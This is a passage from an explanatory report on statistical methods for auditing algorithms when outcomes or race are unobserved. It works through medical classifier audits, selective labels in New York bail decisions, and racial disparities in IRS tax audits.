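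Experts first label a random sample. Within each group, the auditor uses these labels to fit a formula that estimates a patient's chance of having the disease from the audited system's score and decision, and from other information such as age. The auditor then applies the formula to every unlabelled patient and counts each one as a fraction of a sick person. The estimated share of sick people whom the system flags is

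TPR = Σ Dᵢmᵢ / Σ mᵢ

where mᵢ is patient i's estimated chance of disease, and Dᵢ is 1 if the system flagged that patient and 0 if it didn't. The false negative rate is 1 − TPR. Suppose a group has four unlabelled patients. The system flagged two, with chances of 0.9 and 0.6, and did not flag the others, with chances of 0.3 and 0.2. Together they count as two sick people, of whom the system flagged 1.5, so the TPR is 75% and the false negative rate is 25%.

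The formula may describe the disease poorly, so the fit always includes the system's score and decision. This makes the estimated number of sick people match the experts' count among both the flagged and the unflagged patients in the labelled sample. In large samples, the estimated error rates are then correct even if the rest of the formula is wrong. An older method lacks this protection, and in one simulation with 400 labels, its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, they contained it less than 40% of the time because they had narrowed around a wrong estimate.

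Gao and Gronsbell tried *Infairness* on two medical systems and compared its variance with that of an audit using only the labelled patients.

| | Depression, from hospital discharge summaries | Enlarged heart, from CheXpert images |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | White and non-white patients | Men and women |
| Labelled patients | 872 | 500 |
| Unlabelled patients | 28,766 | 64,740 |
| Cut in variance, gap in share of sick people flagged | At least 43.5% | 60.9% |
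| Cut in variance, gap in false positive rates | At least 43.5% | About 49% |

The last figure follows from the paper's efficiency ratio of 1.97, although its text gives 56.3%. Halving the variance reduces uncertainty as much as doubling the number of expert labels would, and makes a confidence interval about 29% narrower. The depression audit found no significant racial difference. In the X-ray audit, the more precise estimate suggested that the classifier detected enlarged hearts at different rates in men and women.

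These gains apply only to chance error. *Infairness* assumes that the expert labels are correct and that the labelled patients are a random sample of the whole pool. If the experts overlooked enlarged hearts in women, the formula would repeat the mistake across all the unlabelled women. If the experts labelled only unusually clear images, the formula might not hold for the rest.

The method also needs enough labels in each group, and its intervals became less reliable in a simulation where the smaller group had only about 40 labels. In MIMIC-CXR, about 6% of the images with a recorded race come from Hispanic patients, so a random sample of 500 would include roughly 15 from Hispanic women. An auditor testing the 2021 finding about Hispanic women could instead randomly select a fixed number of patients from each group, which the method allows. The software's labels could still be one of the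 inputs to the formula, with radiologists' readings as the outcome.

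## Bail decisions in New York: outcomes known only for people released

Court records show pretrial misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends) only for people whom judges released. Nobody can check whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released.

Economists have long studied gaps of this kind. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave them the name "selective labels", used bail as an example, and pointed out that released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) dealt with the same problem and found that an algorithm could make more accurate bail decisions than judges while reducing racial disparities. The problem is difficult because judges see things the records leave out, such as a defendant's manner in court. If they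 use this information well, a detained person will pose a higher risk than a released person with an identical record.

### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose judges release 730 of 1,000 defendants, and 219 of those (30%) commit misconduct. The rate for everyone is then between about 22%, if none of the 270 detained defendants would have done so, and about 49%, if all of them would have. In general, if judges release a share π of defendants and a share m of those commit misconduct, the rate μ for everyone satisfies

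πm ≤ μ ≤ πm + (1 − π)

Error rates have bounds too. Suppose an algorithm would also release 730 people, but not all the same ones, and we count each of its recommendations to detain as a flag.

| | Algorithm recommends release | Algorithm recommends detention |
|---|---|---|
| Judges released | 600 people, 150 with misconduct | 130 people, 69 with misconduct |
| Judges detained | 130 people, outcomes unknown | 140 people, outcomes unknown |

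Among released defendants, the false negative rate is 150/219, or 68%, and the false positive rate is 61/511, or 12%. To get the rates for everyone, let x be the number of the 130 detained people with low scores who would have committed misconduct, and y the number of the 140 with high scores. The false negative rate is then

(150 + x)/(219 + x + y)

It could range from 42%, if x is 0 and y is 140, to 80%, if x is 130 and y is 0. The false positive rate could be from 10% to 31%. With ranges this wide for each group, an auditor could rarely tell which group had the higher error rate.

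Comparing the algorithm with the judges is easier, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. The judges detained 140 people whom the algorithm would also detain, so they are right or wrong about these people together. Among the 130 people whom only the algorithm would detain, it is wrong about 61 and the judges are wrong about 69. Among the 130 whom only the judges detained, the algorithm is wrong about an unknown number, x, and the judges are wrong about the other 130 − x. Counting both kinds of mistake equally, the algorithm makes 2x − 138 more mistakes than the judges. Depending on x, this could be anywhere from 138 fewer mistakes to 122 more.

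A randomized trial can exactly answer the related question of whether judges decide better with an algorithm's advice. D'Amour describes a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that makes this possible. Suppose a court gives judges advice in a random half of 2,000 cases. Without advice, they detain 270 people and release 730, of whom 219 commit misconduct. With advice, they detain 300 and release 700, of whom 190 commit misconduct. Apart from chance, the number of people who would commit misconduct if released, M, is the same in both halves. Without advice, judges wrongly detain 270 − (M − 219) people, or 489 − M. With advice, they wrongly detain 300 − (M − 190), or 490 − M. So the advice prevents 29 wrong releases and causes one extra wrong detention, whatever M is. The court still wouldn't know the error rates, because they depend on M. The calculation assumes that people's behaviour depends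 on whether they are in jail and not on how the judge reached the decision.

### Learning from lenient judges

A court could measure misconduct among all defendants by releasing a random sample, much as a tax office can investigate randomly chosen returns, but few courts would accept the risk. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) instead uses differences in leniency between judges, drawing on records of 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 judges from 2008 to 2013. Judges work on a rotating schedule, so defendants who come to the same courtroom at about the same time get a lenient or a strict judge more or less by chance, and both kinds of judge see similar defendants.

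If one judge released everyone, that judge's cases would show how often defendants in general commit misconduct. No judge does, so the researchers extrapolated. Suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct among 28%, 30% and 32% of the people they release, respectively. A straight line through these points reaches 34% for a judge who releases everyone. An auditor who distrusts the line can still use the most lenient judges' cases to get narrower bounds, here 29% to 39%.

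The researchers audited their own algorithm, which they trained on released defendants using details of the charge and criminal record but not race. They set its threshold to release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges released. They compared its recommendations for white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning that both would commit misconduct if released or that neither would.

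This comparison requires four quantities that the records don't contain, two for each race. One is μ, the share of the group who would commit misconduct if released. The other is ρ, the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release. The researchers estimated ρ in the same way as μ. For each judge, they calculated the share of released defendants who committed misconduct although the algorithm had recommended release, then extrapolated to a judge who releases everyone. If s is the share of the group whom the algorithm would release, the error rates are

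FNR = ρ/μ

FPR = 1 − (s − ρ)/(1 − μ)

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and algorithm recommends release (ρ) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Algorithm recommends release (s), approximate | 78% | 68% |
| False negative rate | 65% | 49% |
| False positive rate, approximate | 15% | 17% |

Of the defendants who would commit misconduct, the algorithm would release about 65% of white people and 49% of Black people. These releases are mistakes from the court's point of view, but they benefit defendants by keeping them out of jail. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the racial gap in release rates is only 2 or 3 percentage points, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. An auditor who compared only false positive rates, which ProPublica emphasised in its audit of COMPAS,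 could therefore have missed the larger gap.

The researchers averaged the two gaps, weighting them by the shares of all defendants who would and would not commit misconduct. The average gap in recommended release rates between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential was 7.9 percentage points. The raw gap was 10.4 points, so differences in misconduct potential explain only about a quarter of it. A simpler algorithm, modelled on a widely used risk tool, gave a gap of 6.7 points.

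### Testing the assumptions

The method assumes that judges are assigned to cases close to randomly, that they affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people, and that the extrapolation is accurate. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) examined these assumptions in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, where they applied the method to the judges' own decisions in the same cases.

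To check the assignment, they tested whether lenient judges got defendants with different characteristics or criminal records. The differences were small and not statistically significant in joint tests (p = 0.30 for white defendants and p = 0.10 for Black defendants), though the second result leaves some doubt.

No test can establish the assumption that judges affect misconduct only through release. A judge who sets cash bail, for example, may give a defendant a financial reason to return to court. Arnold and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because bail judges handle only the bail decision, and because earlier studies found that the amount of bail had no effect of its own on defendants' behaviour. Most people released in New York also paid no bail.

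The extrapolation is harder to defend because its result depends on which curve is used. To estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone, the researchers tried a straight line, a quadratic curve and a local linear fit, which relies mainly on data from the most lenient judges. The 2021 audit used the local linear estimates.

| Method | White misconduct rate | Black misconduct rate | Gap |
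|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 6.2 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 7.5 points |
| Local linear fit | 34.6% | 43.6% | 9.0 points |
| Bounds without assumptions | 20.4% to 43.7% | 23.1% to 53.6% | −20.6 to 33.2 points |

The choice of curve affects the estimates for detained defendants more than these averages suggest. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, and about 27% and 33% of those released committed misconduct. The local linear estimates imply that about 61% of detained white defendants and 67% of detained Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. The straight line implies 58% and 55%. The choice of curve therefore determines which race's detained defendants appear riskier, but both curves imply that judges detained people who were much riskier than those they released.

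The researchers also tested the extrapolation on a quantity they already knew. They used recorded characteristics to predict the chance of misconduct for every defendant, including those in jail, and calculated the average for each race. Then they pretended to have the predictions only for released defendants and extrapolated as before. The 95% interval from the local linear fit contained the correct average for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. This is good evidence that the extrapolation works for recorded characteristics, but not that it works for whatever else judges noticed, because the predictions leave that out.

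The 2022 paper's main finding depends less on the curve than the misconduct rates do. Judges' release rates differed by 4.2 points between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, out of a total gap of 6.8 points after adjusting for courtroom and time. With a white misconduct rate of 34.6%, this disparity would disappear only if the Black rate were 51.6%, close to the highest value the bounds allow. Bounds based on a release rate of 90%, without extrapolating further, put the disparity between 4 and 7 points. The 90% rate is also adjusted, so some judges at that rate released a smaller share of the people they actually saw.

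Arrests are a flawed measure of offending, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. They were also similar when the researchers allowed for changes in judges' leniency over time, although the estimates were then too imprecise to rule out a disparity of zero.

### When missing outcomes distort an audit

An auditor who used data only on released defendants would have estimated the algorithm's racial gap at 6.7 points instead of 7.9. The 1.2-point difference was borderline statistically significant, and Arnold and colleagues conclude that selective labels caused little error here.

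One reason is that judges released most people of both races. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* gives a formula for the distortion that arises when an auditor fills in missing outcomes with predictions. For a comparison of how common an outcome is in two groups,

measured gap = true gap + r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀

where r is the share of a group whose outcomes are missing and ε is the average amount by which the predictions for those people are too high. Suppose an auditor in New York assumed that detained defendants would behave like released defendants of the same race. On the local linear estimates, this assumption makes their misconduct rate 34 points too low for both races. Because judges detained 23.3% of white defendants and 30.5% of Black defendants, the overall rates come out about 8 and 10 points too low. Most of the error cancels, and the measured gap in misconduct is 6.6 points instead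 of 9.0. If a bank refused 20% of one group and 70% of another, the same error of 34 points would distort the gap by 17 points.

Similar release rates don't guarantee that the errors will cancel. Suppose 400 people in each of two groups would commit misconduct, and an algorithm would release 200 of them in each group. Judges also release 200 in each group. In one group, they rely on much the same information as the algorithm, so they release 160 of the people it would release and 40 of those it would detain. In the other, they rely on factors unrelated to its score, so they release 100 of the people it would release and 100 of those it would detain.

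| | Group where judges and algorithm agree more | Group where they are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| True false negative rate | 200/400 = 50% | 200/400 = 50% |
| False negative rate among released people | 160/200 = 80% | 100/200 = 50% |

An audit of released people would find a 30-point gap that doesn't exist. If the groups were reversed, the same pattern could hide a real gap. New York's small correction is therefore weak evidence about lenders or employers, who may reject most applicants and use different information for different groups.

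New York's judges had also made their decisions without this algorithm. They released many people whom it would have detained, and the researchers could see those people's outcomes. If a court followed an algorithm strictly, it would release nobody the algorithm flagged. Among the people released, everyone who committed misconduct would then be a false negative, and nobody could be a false positive. The measured false negative rate would be 100% in both groups and the false positive rate 0%, however unfair the algorithm was. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves the corresponding result for loans: if the auditor sees only approved applicants, the measured gap in approval rates between creditworthy applicants of two groups is always zero. An auditor may therefore learn more from decisions people made before the system was introduced than from the system's own decisions.

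### What to assume without random assignment

Many institutions don't assign cases at random, so an auditor must decide what to assume about the people whose outcomes are missing. In the example of 1,000 defendants, the comparison between the algorithm and the judges depends on the 130 people whom judges detained and the algorithm would release. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the judges if fewer than 69 of these 130 people (53%) would commit misconduct. Among released people with low scores, 150 of 600 (25%) committed misconduct.

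| Assumed misconduct rate of the 130 | Number who would commit misconduct | Algorithm's mistakes compared with the judges' |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, the same as released people with low scores | About 33 | 73 fewer |
| Between 25% and 45% | 33 to 59 | 21 to 73 fewer |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 0 to 130 | 138 fewer to 122 more |

The simplest assumption is that judges' decisions depend only on recorded features, apart from chance. Detained people then resemble released people with the same features, and the auditor can estimate every missing outcome. This is hard to believe, because judges meet the defendants and can respond to things that aren't recorded. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail even when the assumption holds. Judges almost never release people charged with murder, for example, so the data contain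 hardly anyone from whom to estimate how such defendants would behave if released. The paper proposes using cases on which experts consistently agree. That could fill some of the gaps, but it would also preserve any mistake that the experts share.

A more cautious auditor can limit how much the unseen factors matter. In the method of Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, the auditor chooses a lower limit a(x) and an upper limit b(x) for the difference between detained and released people with the same recorded features x:

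a(x) ≤ P(misconduct | detained, x) − P(misconduct | released, x) ≤ b(x)

Setting both limits to zero brings back the assumption that only recorded features matter. Wider limits produce wider bounds on the system's accuracy and error rates. The auditor can also look for the breakdown level, the limit at which the data no longer support the finding. In the example, it is 28 percentage points, the difference between 25% and 53%.

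Rambachan and colleagues applied this to personal loans at a large Australian bank, which knew whether people defaulted only if it had offered them a loan and they had accepted. If unseen factors didn't matter, a standard credit score would be more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how strong those factors would have to be to eliminate this difference in accuracy among all applicants, and left others to judge whether that was plausible. Their assumptions also changed which applicants a new credit score would class as risky, which could affect who got a loan.

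The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to choose the limits. Data can help. In lending, for example, defaults on other loans may be known even for people the bank refused. Random assignment of decision-makers can also supply limits. In the New York estimates, the misconduct rate is 34 percentage points higher for detained defendants than for released defendants, which gives some idea of what is realistic. Recorded features would explain part of this difference, but a breakdown level of 28 points no longer looks very safe, so an auditor with the example's data should hesitate to say that the algorithm beats the judges.

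Researchers can also assume nothing and ask a question that can be answered from the data. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether some other algorithm would be more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in their selection rates. Under US employment law, a hiring practice can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative exists. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no alternative improves its fairness or its accuracy for either group without making another of these three worse.

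Their test makes the assumption most favorable to the current algorithm, that it is right about everyone whose outcome is missing. Suppose that, among 1,000 people in one group, the current algorithm and an alternative disagree about 80. The other 920 don't affect the comparison. Judges released 60 of the 80, and the alternative was right about 45 of them and the current algorithm about 15. Judges detained the other 20. Even if the current algorithm is right about all 20, the alternative makes 45 − 15 − 20 = 10 fewer mistakes. If the alternative is right about all 20, it makes 50 fewer.

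Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that if the current algorithm fails this test, a single alternative makes fewer mistakes in both groups, whatever the missing outcomes are, without widening the gap between selection rates. They also show how to construct this alternative and how large an improvement it guarantees. This is a much stronger conclusion than selective labels usually allow. But if the algorithm passes, the auditor learns only that it would be on the frontier for some possible set of missing outcomes. The test also requires that every kind of person in the data include some people with each known outcome, which would exclude the kinds of defendants whom judges never release.

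The result covers only one measure of fairness, equal selection rates, which the researchers chose because it doesn't depend on the missing outcomes. This measure may suit hiring better than bail. If misconduct potential differs between groups, as it appears to in New York, an algorithm that releases the same share of each group will generally treat people with the same misconduct potential differently. As of the October 2026 draft, the software and real applications were still in development, so it is not yet known how often an algorithm in use would fail the test.

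### Building an algorithm from the same data

Selective labels also affect the algorithms that developers train on them. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used New York's judges to correct for this. They studied risk scores that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, as most bail tools do. For such scores, the racial gap between people with the same misconduct potential is

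Δ = Σ Γₖβₖ

where βₖ is the weight on input k, and Γₖ is the difference in that input between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely than white defendants with the same misconduct potential to have a felony conviction, and the score adds 0.1 for such a conviction. This input then adds 0.01, or 1 percentage point, to the gap in predicted risk.

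The researchers estimated each Γₖ by extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone. They then subtracted it from that input for every Black defendant and trained a new model on the adjusted inputs. The September 2024 version of the paper gives these results for 567,687 cases:

| Model | Racial gap in predicted risk at the same misconduct potential | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on released defendants | 2.5 points | 0.24 |
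| Corrected for missing outcomes | 2.7 points | About 12.5% lower |
| Corrected, with adjusted inputs | 0 | 12.1% lower |

The missing outcomes made the original model noticeably less accurate for defendants as a whole but hardly changed the racial gap, which agrees with the small correction in the 2021 audit. An auditor who found that selective labels had little effect on a disparity could therefore be wrong to assume the same about accuracy.

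Arnold and colleagues call the result a "free lunch" because the final model is both fairer and more accurate than the original. But the extra accuracy comes from correcting for the missing outcomes, which a court could do without adjusting the inputs. Removing the racial gap reduces accuracy so slightly that the loss would be a weak reason to keep the gap. A more serious obstacle is legal, because the adjustment treats defendants differently by race, and the researchers say it is unclear whether US law would allow it.

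## US tax audits: random checks and unknown race

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), selects some tax returns for investigation at random, which few courts would risk doing with their cases. In a tax audit, people must show that they reported their income correctly and qualify for the benefits they claimed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how often the IRS selects Black and non-Black taxpayers, using about 148 million returns for 2014 and the 780,000 tax audits that followed. The IRS learns whether someone underreported tax only if it examines the return, which is the same selective-labels problem as in bail decisions. It also doesn't record taxpayers' race.

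Much of the study concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers and was worth up to $6,143 in 2014. The credit is refundable, so the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it, and they were more than four times as likely as others to get a tax audit, nearly always by post. A program called the Dependent Database, which did not use race as an input, automatically selected the returns for about three-quarters of these tax audits using rules and risk scores.

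### Random tax audits as a check sample

Each year the IRS examines roughly 14,000 returns drawn at random from different categories of taxpayer. Examiners check them almost line by line, so the results show how much tax people underreport in general, not just those who looked suspicious. Elzayn and colleagues pooled five years of these checks, 71,878 in all, to make their estimates more precise.

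Random tax audits are expensive because they are so thorough. For an EITC claimant without a substantial business, an ordinary tax audit costs about $23 in examiners' time and a random one about $264. For a claimant with a substantial business, the figures are $370 and $1,111. Even an ordinary audit also takes taxpayers about 31 hours on average, and a random sample necessarily includes many people who did nothing wrong.

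The results of ordinary tax audits are a poor substitute, both because of how the IRS selects returns and because of how it records cases where people don't reply. GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency, says that when people don't answer the IRS's letters, the IRS closes the case as a change to the return, as if it had found an error. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Someone who has moved house may never see the letter, so the records can show a false claim when the return was correct. GAO warns that because the IRS uses past results to plan new tax audits, it may select the kinds of people who don't reply instead of those who break the rules.

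Examiners can miss income even when they check a return line by line, because cash payments and foreign accounts may not appear in the documents they compare it with, such as bank statements and employers' reports. Elzayn and colleagues expect this to matter little for EITC claimants, because earlier research found such errors mainly among the richest taxpayers. That is less reassuring for claimants who run small businesses, since their customers may pay in cash. If examiners missed more income in one racial group than in the other, the random audits would not reveal it.

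The random sample makes it possible to ask whether people who underreport by the same amount have the same chance of a tax audit. By Bayes' rule,

P(tax audit | race, amount) = P(amount | tax audit, race) × P(tax audit | race) / P(amount | race)

Suppose the IRS examines 3% of a group, and 20% of the people it examines had underreported by more than $5,000. If random tax audits show that 10% of the whole group underreported by that much, then those who did have a 6% chance of a tax audit (0.20 × 3% / 0.10). Elzayn and colleagues made this calculation for EITC claimants at 11 levels of underreporting, starting with none. Black claimants had a higher tax audit rate than non-Black claimants at every level.

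One term in the formula comes from ordinary tax audits, in which some people never answer the IRS's letters. If the IRS recorded some Black claimants as underreporting when they had made no error, the gap among people with correct returns is even wider than the estimate.

### Estimating race from names and neighbourhoods

To estimate each taxpayer's race, the researchers combined three clues: first name, surname and neighbourhood, meaning a census area of 600 to 3,000 people. The calculation starts from the odds that anyone in the population is Black and multiplies them by a ratio for each clue. Suppose 12% of people are Black. A taxpayer has a first name that is three times as common among Black people as among others, and a surname that is twice as common. Black people are also four times as likely as others to live in the taxpayer's neighbourhood. The odds are then

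0.12/0.88 × 3 × 2 × 4 ≈ 3.3

which is a probability of about 77%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the three clues are unrelated within each racial group, which isn't quite true because relatives often share a surname and live near each other. The estimates are still informative, but they are too rough to sort individuals by race. Among North Carolina taxpayers whose race the researchers could check, a 50% cut-off would have identified 68% of Black taxpayers, and about a third of the people labelled Black would have been mislabelled. The researchers therefore used the probabilities themselves instead of assigning each taxpayer a race.

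### Two estimates that can bracket the true gap

Let b be a person's estimated probability of being Black, and let Y be 1 if that person had a tax audit and 0 otherwise. The probabilistic estimate counts each person partly in each group, so someone with a b of 0.77 counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one:

Dₚ = Σ bᵢYᵢ / Σ bᵢ − Σ (1 − bᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ (1 − bᵢ)

The linear estimate is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the data, which gives the predicted difference between people with a b of 1 and people with a b of 0:

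Dₗ = Σ (Yᵢ − Ȳ)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²

Neither is exactly right. Let D be the true gap and B be 1 for people who are Black and 0 for others. If the probabilities are well calibrated and the sample is large,

Dₚ = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

Dₗ = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if Black taxpayers are audited more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability are audited more often. When both are positive, the probabilistic estimate is too low and the linear estimate is too high, so the true gap lies between them.

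There are reasons to expect both. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried claimants seem to face more EITC audits, a difference that names and addresses capture only partly. Some research also finds that Black people with distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and at some income levels people with less income face more audits.

An invented example has two neighbourhoods of 1,000 taxpayers each.

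| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black taxpayers | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Their tax audits | 4 (2%) | 32 (4%) | 36 (3.6%) |
| Non-Black taxpayers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Their tax audits | 8 (1%) | 6 (3%) | 14 (1.4%) |
| All tax audits | 12 | 38 | 50 |

The true gap is 2.2 percentage points. An auditor who knows only the make-up of each neighbourhood and its total number of tax audits would give everyone in the first a 20% probability of being Black and everyone in the second an 80% probability. The probabilistic estimate of the tax-audit rate is then (0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 38)/1,000, or 3.28%, for Black taxpayers and 1.72% for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 1.56 points. The linear estimate uses the rise in the tax-audit rate between the neighbourhoods, which is 2.6 points as the probability goes from 20% to 80%. Extending that trend from 0% to 100% gives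 a gap of 4.33 points. The true gap lies between the two estimates.

Now suppose that all 12 tax audits in the first neighbourhood went to non-Black taxpayers, and that 25 of the 38 in the second went to Black taxpayers and 13 to non-Black taxpayers. Each group then has 25 tax audits, and the true gap is zero. The auditor sees the same totals as before and reports the same range, which is now wrong.

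The auditor would get no warning from the range, because the two estimates always have the same sign. The probabilistic estimate equals the linear one multiplied by Var(b)/(b̄(1 − b̄)), which is 0.36 in this example and can't be negative. So a range that excludes zero is not enough to show the gap's direction. To infer the direction, the auditor also needs the first condition, that Black people have tax audits at least as often as others with the same estimated probability of being Black. If it holds, the true gap is at least as large as the probabilistic estimate, even if the second condition fails.

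Kallus, Mao and Zhou derived bounds that need neither condition. In the example, all 50 tax audits could have gone to Black taxpayers or all 50 to non-Black taxpayers, so the gap could be anything from −5 to +5 points. Elzayn and colleagues report that such bounds could not establish the direction of the gap in the IRS data either. Tax audits are so rare that almost any division of them between the races is possible. Applying the same reasoning to the study's figures for 20 bands of estimated probability gives a gap of anywhere from about −0.5 to +4.3 points.

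Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) explain in *De-Biasing the Bias* that error rates are harder to compare than selection rates when race is uncertain. Suppose a medical system misses 200 of 1,000 sick patients. The race probabilities imply that 60 of the missed patients and 240 of the detected ones are Black, which gives a false negative rate of 20% for Black patients. If the true numbers are 80 and 220, the rate is 26.7%. The probabilities are then too low by an average of 10 percentage points among missed patients and too high by an average of 2.5 among detected ones. An auditor who doesn't know the true numbers can vary these two average errors in a sensitivity analysis.

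### Checking the conditions against voter records

North Carolina's voter register includes the race many voters gave when they registered. Treasury economists matched the register to tax returns by name and address, and found matches for about 2.5 million taxpayers, or 47% of those in the state. The researchers could then calculate both covariances directly, and both were positive for taxpayers in general and for EITC claimants (p < 0.01).

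In the matched data, the true gap was 0.8 percentage points. After a correction to the race probabilities, the two estimates would have been about 0.5 and 1.1 points. For EITC claimants, the true gap was 1.8 points, between estimates of 1.2 and 2.6. Among people who did not claim the credit, the second covariance was indistinguishable from zero, so the linear estimate may not be an upper limit for them.

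The match leaves out people who never registered to vote or who have since moved, and they may differ in ways that affect tax audits. Weighting the sample to resemble US taxpayers did not change the result for taxpayers overall or for EITC claimants. Voter records from six other states gave similar results, but all seven states are in the South, so the conditions are less certain elsewhere. Elzayn and colleagues also cite a separate study that found a gap in a national sample of tenants in subsidised housing.

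### The gap in tax-audit rates

| | All taxpayers | EITC claimants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 148.3 million | 28.3 million | 120.0 million |
| Black tax-audit rate, probabilistic and linear | 1.24%, 1.71% | 2.99%, 3.73% | 0.40%, 0.47% |
| Non-Black tax-audit rate, probabilistic and linear | 0.43%, 0.36% | 1.04%, 0.85% | 0.30%, 0.29% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.81 to 1.34 | 1.95 to 2.89 | 0.10 to 0.18 |

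Overall, Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. Chance has little effect on these estimates because the data include so many returns. The 95% interval for the lower estimate of the gap in audit rates is 0.81 to 0.82 percentage points, or 0.73 to 0.91 after allowing for uncertainty in the data on names and places. The lower and upper estimates differ by about half a point because each taxpayer's race is unknown, and more returns would not narrow that difference. Other ways of estimating race, including one that used only addresses, gave lower estimates of 0.70 to 1.02 points and upper estimates of 1.27 to 1.74.

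Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, but that does not fully explain the gap. The gap among claimants is larger than the overall gap, and it was widest for unmarried men with dependents, at more than 4 points. The researchers attribute 70% to 73% of the overall gap to differences among claimants and about 20% to how often each group claims the credit. Two other ways of dividing up the gap put the share from differences among claimants anywhere from 32% to 83%.

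### Targeting unpaid tax instead of overclaimed credits

According to government documents, the Dependent Database is meant to find people who don't qualify for refundable credits. The choice of target had also mattered greatly in the health-care algorithm. The researchers used the random tax audits to simulate other targets. They ranked the EITC claimants in the random sample in four ways and selected the top 1.45% each time, the share of claimants the IRS actually examined. Two rankings used the errors examiners had found, which the IRS couldn't know in advance, and the other two used a model's predictions.

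| Claimants ranked by | Black tax-audit rate | Non-Black tax-audit rate | Underreported tax found per year | Examiners' time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Actual total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |

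Ranking by predicted overclaims nearly reproduces the IRS's actual rates of 2.99% and 1.04%. Ranking by total underreported tax reverses the gap.

The reversal comes from unreported business income. Some claimants earn a lot from a business but report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. They can owe far more than the largest possible credit, and those with the most unreported business income are disproportionately non-Black. Errors about children, however, are more common on Black claimants' returns. Examiners in the random tax audits disallowed at least one dependent for about 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure contributes to this difference, because an unmarried partner who helps to support a child often can't claim that child.

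The estimates for the simulation are less certain than those for actual tax audits. The voter records supported the two conditions for the IRS's own selections, but the conditions may not hold for a different selection rule. The dollar figures also don't account for appeals or for debts that the IRS never collects. Still, the reversal is large and appears in both the probabilistic and the linear estimates.

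Prediction errors widen the gap further, from 1.08 points when ranking by actual overclaims to 1.75 when ranking by predicted overclaims. The random tax audits also made it possible to check the IRS's own flag for children who don't qualify. The flag wrongly marked about 5% of Black claimants without such an error and 3% of non-Black ones. It missed 76% of Black claimants with an error and 84% of non-Black ones. Both differences lead to more tax audits of Black claimants, although the lower miss rate also means the flag catches a larger share of their real errors.

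Missing records may be one cause of the gap. The IRS uses birth certificates to check how a claimant is related to a child, and the father's identity was missing for 54% of children on Black claimants' returns and 37% of those on other returns. When the researchers removed six inputs strongly related to race from their own model of overclaims, the gap shrank substantially and the model still detected a similar amount of underreported tax.

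### What the IRS has changed

The study first appeared as a working paper in January 2023. In a letter to Congress that September, the IRS (2023) said that its internal work had confirmed the general findings and that it had made initial changes to how it selects EITC claimants for tax audits. Its commissioner at the time, Danny Werfel, also planned to substantially reduce tax audits by mail of people claiming refundable credits. The IRS closed nearly 260,000 EITC tax audits in the 2022 fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts*.

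The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes further changes. The IRS had introduced a new risk score for EITC claims and was testing whether healthcare tax forms could fill gaps in its records of children's parents. The subcommittee could not tell from the available data whether these measures would reduce the disparity.

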